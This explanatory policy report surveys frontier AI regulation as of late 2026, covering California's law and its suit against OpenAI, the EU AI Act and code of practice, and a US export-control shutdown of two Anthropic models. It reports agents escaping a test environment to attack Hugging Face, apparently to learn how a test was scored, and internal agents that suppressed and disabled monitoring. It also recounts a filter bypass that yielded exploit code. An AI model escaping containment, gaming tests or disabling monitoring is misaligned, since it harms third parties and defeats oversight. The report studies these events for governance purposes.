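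The Carnegie report identifies early decisions that could shape the system for years, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California must strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The July break-in illustrates the reporting problem, because under the state's reading of the law, no report was required on one of the year's most important incidents.

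It is also uncertain which developers the law covers. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, counted only three models above the 10^26 threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so the real number was probably higher. If only the developer can check whether a model passes the threshold, it has some room to decide whether the law applies to it. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it has to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

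Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since taken jobs at organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses these moves, which are a reason for some caution but also suggest that few people have the expertise to design such rules.

### The federal effort to override state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. Supporters of preemption argue that AI developers should not face different rules in fifty states. Opponents fear that Congress would remove the state laws and put little in their place.

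In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

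The most detailed proposal came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would bar states for three years from enacting or enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI within their borders. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft closely follows the state laws on frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers, but allows penalties of up to $1 million a day. A 30-day breach could therefore cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court there treated it as one violation.

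Despite the draft's heavier penalties, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption of state law, though he calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. For example, it would probably suspend the Illinois audit requirement before the first audits began. States would also be unable to respond for three years if a new danger appeared and Congress failed to act.

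In June, press reports suggested that the White House might offer technology firms some preemption if they supported a package of online safety bills. Opposition to such a deal also came from groups that favour light regulation, such as the R Street Institute, whose *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) urged the companies to refuse.

Senator Maria Cantwell's separate framework was under discussion in October. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules. Those rules are fairly uniform for now. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that they could become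 a national standard in practice. By November 2026, Congress had not passed a law to replace the state laws.

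## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on November 16, 2026, although by the state's reading, SB 53 did not require the company to report it. The state sued under two much older laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans misleading business practices, and a public nuisance statute from 1872. Neither mentions AI, so a federal law that overrode only AI-specific state rules might leave both in place. The lawsuit will test whether California can use general laws to punish a developer for breaking safety promises that carried no penalty of their own.

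### The break-in and the investigation

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep in an isolated test environment attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California counts roughly 17,600 hostile actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

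Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. METR, which also investigated, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. Attorneys general from Pennsylvania and other states asked the company for more information (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. That month OpenAI also disclosed six more cases of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

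On September 30 Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. He announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state says OpenAI sent back little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

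### Allegations and admissions

The state sets out its case in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It makes the allegations "based on information and belief", a lawyers' phrase for claims that a party believes but has not yet proved. OpenAI has already acknowledged some of the underlying facts:

| | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What the state alleges |
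|---|---|---|
| The attack | Its models got past the controls isolating them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own | The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment |
| Warning signs | It found out from Hugging Face | It ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks |
| Other incidents | It has disclosed some of them publicly | It admitted more than 80 to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly |
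| Safeguards | It is adding more isolated test environments, tighter internet limits and more monitoring | It broke its own policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure |

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the state's account of the subpoena.

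No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI can answer them or file a demurrer, a request to dismiss the case on the ground that the alleged facts, even if true, would not break the law. Bonta has continued to argue his case publicly, writing in his November 22 newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

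### Misleading statements about safety

The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. Courts disagree about how to define an unfair one, but many weigh the harm it does against the company's reasons for it. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state must show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but it doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive them or that anyone lost money.

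OpenAI might object that a safety framework is not an advertisement. Nike made a similar argument when a Californian sued it over statements defending the conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled that a company's statements about its own practices can count as commercial speech, even in press releases and letters. Nike settled the following year, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

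The exact wording of OpenAI's assurances therefore matters. If the company told customers that it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring, but did not, the statement was false when OpenAI made it. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company can sincerely promise better monitoring and then fail to build it. A claim such as "we take safety seriously" is probably too vague to be legally misleading.

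The state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. A court might have to decide whether readers would take that part as a plan or as a description of what OpenAI was already doing. The state accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies as well. A rule that nobody outside the company had seen could not have misled the public, though breaking it might still help show carelessness.

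### When silence becomes deception

The gap between the 80 incidents and the 27 is the state's clearest example of an omission. If both figures are right and cover the same kind of event, OpenAI kept at least 53 losses of control from the public. But companies have no general duty to publish everything that goes wrong.

California courts treat silence as deceptive in certain circumstances. An appeal court listed four of them in *LiMandri v. Judkins* (1997), a dispute between private parties. A company may have to disclose an important fact if it has a special relationship of trust with the other party, alone knows the fact, actively hides it, or has disclosed only some of the facts in a way that misleads. The last is the most natural argument against OpenAI, because it did publish some incidents.

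If OpenAI presented the 27 incidents as a complete list, the list was false. If it offered them as examples, readers had less reason to think there were no others. If it described them as all the serious incidents, the state would need to show that some of the remaining 53 were serious too. OpenAI might also have discovered some incidents after publishing the list, or used a broader definition of losing control when it answered investigators. The two totals alone don't show which of these happened.

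The missing incidents must also have been important enough to affect a reasonable customer's decisions. A hospital choosing whether to let an OpenAI agent into its computer systems would probably want to know that the company had lost control of agents 80 times. OpenAI could reply that the hospital would get a different product, since the state itself says that OpenAI adds safeguards to its public models and leaves them out during experiments.

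This part of the law gives developers a reason to publish less. If OpenAI had disclosed no incidents, the state could not have argued that its disclosures were incomplete. In October the company also reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cites that report in the lawsuit as evidence against it. A duty to report every loss of control would remove most of this incentive, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent.

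### Public nuisance

The state could bring a similar nuisance claim against a developer that had never published a safety framework, because the claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised. A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. Courts have applied the idea to polluted rivers, blocked roads and gang activity. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI caused or helped cause it.

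Scale may be the hardest of these to prove. The July attack was over within days, and its main victim was one company. The state therefore points to other incidents, including attacks on databases of computer code and on a foreign government's health records. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also fears escaped agents could interfere with power grids and hospitals. A court can act against a threatened nuisance, but it will want evidence that the harm is likely.

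The parties will also dispute what is reasonable. Testing a model's hacking ability is valuable, but testers would learn little about what a thief could do with the model if it refused every request to hack. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to remove some safeguards during tests. The state's better argument is that a company that removes them needs stronger containment and closer monitoring.

American courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In California, local governments won a judgment against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for use in homes despite knowing it was hazardous. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, partly because the state's nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. California's claim against OpenAI partly avoids that objection because OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging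 Face and had not sold them to any customer. The case therefore resembles one against a factory whose own chemicals leak into a river.

The lead paint case also shows how long such claims can take. The suit began in 2000, the trial court ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion in 2014, and the parties settled for $305 million in 2019.

### What the state wants

The state seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. This is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but a court may find many more violations. Together, the defendants would owe $265,000 if the court counted each of the 53 undisclosed incidents as a violation, or $5 billion if it instead counted a million misleading messages to customers.

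Courts have used the second method. In 2020, a California judge found that Johnson & Johnson had made about 275,000 misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or $344 million in total. An appeals court later reduced this to $302 million. The amount in OpenAI's case would depend on how many misleading statements the state could identify and how many people received them. Judges also consider how serious and deliberate the violations were, and how much the company can afford.

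The state wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and to surrender profits from the alleged violations. In 2023, California lawmakers gave the attorney general the power to seek such profits. The profits will be hard to calculate because customers did not pay for the tests that went wrong. The state would have to estimate how much business OpenAI gained by appearing safer than it was, or how much it saved by leaving out safeguards.

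### Whether a court order could halt development

The state also wants an injunction requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. Such an order could stop some work even if it doesn't explicitly require a halt. For example, a judge might forbid OpenAI to test models with advanced hacking abilities unless it isolates and continuously monitors them. OpenAI would have to stop those tests until it had those controls in place, but could keep training and selling other models.

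The effect could be much wider if the judge required OpenAI to show that no agent would escape again. There may be no known way to prove this for the most capable models, so the company might have to suspend work on them indefinitely. Judges usually avoid orders that a defendant cannot carry out, and OpenAI would certainly appeal, so a narrower order about how the company runs its tests is more likely.

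An injunction would at least let a judge, rather than OpenAI, decide whether training could restart. The judge would probably need technical advisers to assess the evidence. On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Headwaters Wire reports, citing the complaint, that the pause ended on October 1. OpenAI itself made the decision to resume after six days.

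A judge can issue the order before trial, as a preliminary injunction, if the state seems likely to win. California courts then generally presume that the public's interest outweighs the harm to the defendant. That presumption is weaker if the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and OpenAI might argue that losing months in a close race would do so.

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups made a much broader demand in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They wrote that "Defendants must be stopped" in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

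These groups rely on the same law, but as private plaintiffs they must show that the practice cost them money or property, which the attorney general need not do. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by showing what it spent to counter a practice that threatens its mission. That may let the groups sue, but they would still have to persuade a judge to stop five companies because of future dangers.

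Bonta may also have leverage over OpenAI from its 2025 restructuring. When he cleared it, the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and a committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring, announced that the committee could halt a model's release. That power would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI had not released the models involved.

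### Federal action against deceptive claims

Federal agencies can also apply older laws to AI. Wildeford gives the example of a political consultant who used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on automated phone calls.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices nationwide, is the more relevant agency for safety promises. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. The FTC can therefore treat a broken safety promise much as California does, and need not prove that anyone was hurt. To call a practice unfair instead, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury.

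The FTC often cannot fine a company for a first deception. It usually orders the company to change the practice, and the company can face large penalties if it breaks that order. In the best-known example, the FTC accused Facebook in November 2011 of breaking its privacy promises and announced an agreement to settle at the same time. The commission gave the order final approval in August 2012, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A frontier developer could train several generations of models in the eight years between the accusation and the penalty.

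Members of the public cannot sue under the FTC Act, so enforcement depends on the commission's priorities. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, after the Trump administration told it to review actions that might burden AI innovation. A state attorney general can bring a case when the federal government won't, which is one reason the dispute over preemption matters.

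### Negligence and industry practice

A company that suffers harm can sue for negligence without proving that anyone lied. It must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Wildeford cites *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, in which Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung describe how negligence law could apply to AI. The Hugging Face attack has elements of two of their examples, a company whose careless development releases a computer worm and an AI system that pursues its goal in a harmful way.

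Courts often compare a company with its peers. If most developers had promised to monitor agents during tests and did so, a jury could treat a developer's failure to monitor them as careless, even if that developer had made no such promise. A practice that appears only in published frameworks is weaker evidence, because companies may not follow it.

OpenAI's reply to California suggests how a developer might use the same argument in its defence. If every major lab has trouble containing its agents, OpenAI may have been no more careless than the others. But American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner lost two barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned of. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because radios were cheap and useful.

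Causation would be unusually easy to prove in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its models did it. Proving causation would be much harder if a criminal had used a model to plan an attack, because the developer could argue that the criminal was responsible or that the same help was available elsewhere.

The harm is less certain. Hugging Face could claim the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, but courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence. After a 2015 gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not recover lost income unless they had also suffered personal injury or property damage. A company that had to shut down for a week because an agent attacked its internet provider might face the same problem.

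Florida included a negligence claim when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harms the state attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state also alleged deceptive practices and public nuisance, and sought up to $10,000 per violation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI separately in October, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages.

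Negligence law generally compensates people after they are harmed, often years later. It can still deter a developer that expects to pay for the damage it does, but no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe. The advocacy groups' complaint cites Anthropic's November warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover such an event. Once a possible award is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one gives the company little more reason to take care.

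## The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to look for serious risks and reduce them in advance, whether or not they have promised to. California, by contrast, sued only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that don't meet the Act's requirements and demand that they withdraw a model from the European market. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that describes how to comply.

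### Duties for all general-purpose models

This part of the Act concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather does not qualify, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

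Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's current text of the Act, developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information about the model to businesses that build on it. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open models need not provide the documentation or the information for businesses, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

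### The threshold for systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the abilities of the most advanced models. *Article 51* presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Under the guidelines' rough formula for some large language models, the number of training operations is about six times the number of parameters, or weights, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold. Developers should make this estimate before the main training run. If they expect to cross the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, which may therefore learn of a model months before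 its release.

A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It might use forecast test scores to show that the model will not match the most advanced ones. Those models improve over time, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might have matched them in 2024 but fallen far short by 2026. A developer cannot argue that its model has good safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk rather than proof that there is none. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

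The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable or has an equivalent impact. Under *Article 52*, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four further duties:

- test the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
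- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against theft and attack

Article 55 does not name any tests or define an adequate level of protection. The EU left such details to the code of practice.

### Negotiating and signing the code

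Thirteen independent experts wrote the code for the AI Office, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups on safety. Between September 2024 and July 2025 the experts produced three drafts and took comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which some campaign groups criticised as privileged access. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act and about three weeks before the duties took effect.

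The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is meant for developers of models with systemic risk. About two dozen companies initially signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

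### The safety and security chapter

A signatory must write a safety framework, much as companies promised at Seoul, and give it to the AI Office. The framework must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, the company defines measurable levels of risk and explains which it would accept, with a margin for error.

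Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a report on its tests and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company generally needs outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

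The chapter includes a conditional halt. A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce them and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. It may resume once it finds the risks acceptable. The company makes this finding itself, using criteria it wrote, so the halt shares some weaknesses with the Seoul promise.

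The main difference from the Seoul commitments is that a regulator can examine how the company reached its decision. The AI Office can compare the framework with the report on a particular model, ask for the underlying test results and evaluate the model itself.

A vague framework also protects a company less in the EU than in California, because the Act itself requires testing that reflects the state of the art. A developer that promised only "appropriate external testing" would still have to show that its tests met that standard.

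### What a signature changes

The code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code explains that signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, and that the Commission will focus on whether they follow it. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in other ways, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. xAI gets the benefits of signing only for the safety chapter.

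Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act gives a stronger legal presumption of compliance to companies that follow official European technical standards, once these exist. The Commission must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine.

A signatory can withdraw at any time. It would lose these advantages but would still have to assess and reduce the risks of its models.

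### The Commission's powers

The Commission can request documents and other information under Article 91. It must state the request's purpose and deadline, and warn the developer about the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

If the information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the source code and weights. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which could stop the developer from learning the tests and training its model to pass them.

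Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a developer to meet its basic duties or, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, to add safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses any of these requests. Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before the Commission asks a developer to withdraw a model, but a court would probably want strong evidence that withdrawal was necessary.

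In urgent cases, the July regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission must find a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention such orders, so a developer might argue that the Commission had no authority to create them.

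Neither Article 93 nor the July regulation specifies when a withdrawn model may return. During talks with the AI Office, a developer can offer to add safeguards, and the Commission can make that offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, OpenAI might offer to isolate all its hacking tests and let an outsider inspect them every month. If the Commission made these commitments binding and OpenAI then broke them, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

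### Fines and dates

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. This includes failing to provide documents or access to a model. The 7 percent maximum mentioned in some reports, such as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), applies to prohibited uses of AI.

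For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million. If the developer thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught and fined, the expected penalty is at most €225 million, compared with $250,000 for a single violation in California at the same odds. But 3 percent of annual turnover is only about 11 days' revenue, so a developer might still accept the fine to avoid a long delay.

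Before imposing a fine, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply. It normally has five years to act, although investigative steps can restart this period and extend the limit to ten. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the power to enforce them took effect a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The guidelines treat later versions built on the same main training run as the same model, so a developer may be able to keep updating an old model before having to comply fully.

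The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It did not change the fines for general-purpose models or the date enforcement began.

### Models in training or internal use

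The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The Commission interprets the Act more broadly, at least for models that a developer intends to sell in Europe. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins when its main training run starts, and developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from then on.

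Whether the Act covers internal use is also disputed. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company can place its own model on the market by building it into a system that it puts into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. The Act could therefore cover a powerful model that a developer's staff use in Paris, but it is less clear whether it covers one used only in San Francisco.

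| Situation | Do the safety duties apply? | Can the Commission stop the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model intended for Europe | Yes, in the Commission's view | It can demand safeguards after an evaluation, but has no explicit power to halt training |
| Using a model only inside the company | Possibly, if the use is in the EU | No explicit power |
| Selling a model in Europe | Yes | It can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
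| Training and selling a model only outside Europe | No | No |

The Commission might argue that pausing a dangerous test counts as a safeguard it can demand. No court has considered this, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model" as reportable incidents, and mention cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights out of the company. OpenAI may therefore have had to report the Hugging Face attack in Europe, though not in California. It could reply that the Act did not yet cover models it was still testing, or that the attack breached another company's systems, not its own.

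Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office had been meeting developers for a year before it could fine them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these meetings its "first tool of choice" and says it will use formal powers where meetings are not enough. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models.

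On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The requests went to more than 30 companies and also covered copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes a shift from a very cooperative approach to expecting companies to have already prepared.

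On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to the incidents involving OpenAI's agents by calling on developers to get their advanced models "under control". He also raised the possibility of a recall, which the Commission had not previously done in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, there was no public report that the Commission had used these powers to fine a developer or force one to withdraw a model. That is not surprising after four months, but it means that nobody has tested the more severe powers.

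### Disputes over enforcement

The AI Office may have too few people to enforce the rules. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, or about one for each company that received a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

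The Commission is hiring, and it can use outside experts. But it must consider whether those experts have recently worked for the developer, and the people who know a company's models best are often evaluators the company has already hired. The guidelines acknowledge that the field of outside evaluation is still developing.

Companies complain that the rules are burdensome and vague, although more precise rules might be more burdensome. Words such as "adequate" and "acceptable" make it hard for a developer to know when it has done enough, but they also let regulators demand better tests as the science improves, without a new law. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years. The heaviest duties apply only to the most advanced models, and a business that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of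 the computing power used to train the original.

In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems, citing late technical standards and a heavier burden than expected. It kept to the schedule for general-purpose models. Mistral signed the code despite having asked for the pause.

The US government has also pressed Europe to relax its rules. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025, and that April the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The EU finished the code anyway. It may find US pressure harder to resist when enforcing the rules, because most of the developers it could fine are American and the US could retaliate with tariffs.

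Developers can also keep their models out of Europe. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer some of its new models there, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training, so it is poor evidence that the Act's safety duties lead developers to withhold models. But a developer that stays out of the European market avoids those duties. A recall would also remove a model only from Europe, so agents running on computers in California could still attack a European hospital.

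## The US order that took two Anthropic models off the market

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls, the rules on what Americans may send abroad, to make Anthropic shut off its two newest models within hours. Unlike the European Commission, the US government has no AI law that lets it make a developer withdraw a model. Access to the models returned 19 days later, after Anthropic had added a filter and made several promises to the government.

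### From the executive order to the shutdown

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for reviewing models before release. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

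Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, while the agencies were still designing the framework. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public, with filters that block dangerous requests about hacking. It offered Mythos, which has fewer filters, only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, which it had set up in April for Mythos Preview.

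Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and acted on June 12.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the executive order on voluntary review |
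| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce allows some organisations to use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
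| Early August | The White House completes the review framework but does not publish it |

### Why everyone lost access

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use the two models, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. Americans could legally have kept their access, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It therefore announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

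Checking each customer's passport would not have solved the problem, because many businesses build AI models into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for such businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that the restriction could extend to any internal tool that passes requests to the models. Suppose a Texas company used Fable in its helpdesk, and an Indian engineer working there on a visa asked it a question. On the government's reading, that could be an export to India, although Anthropic would see only a request from the company.

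The government may have wanted a complete shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials used a rule about foreigners because they knew Anthropic could comply only by removing access for everyone. It cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and who wanted the model "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own security. Those remarks make little sense if officials were worried only about foreign users, but they come from one anonymous source.

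### How export controls can reach a model

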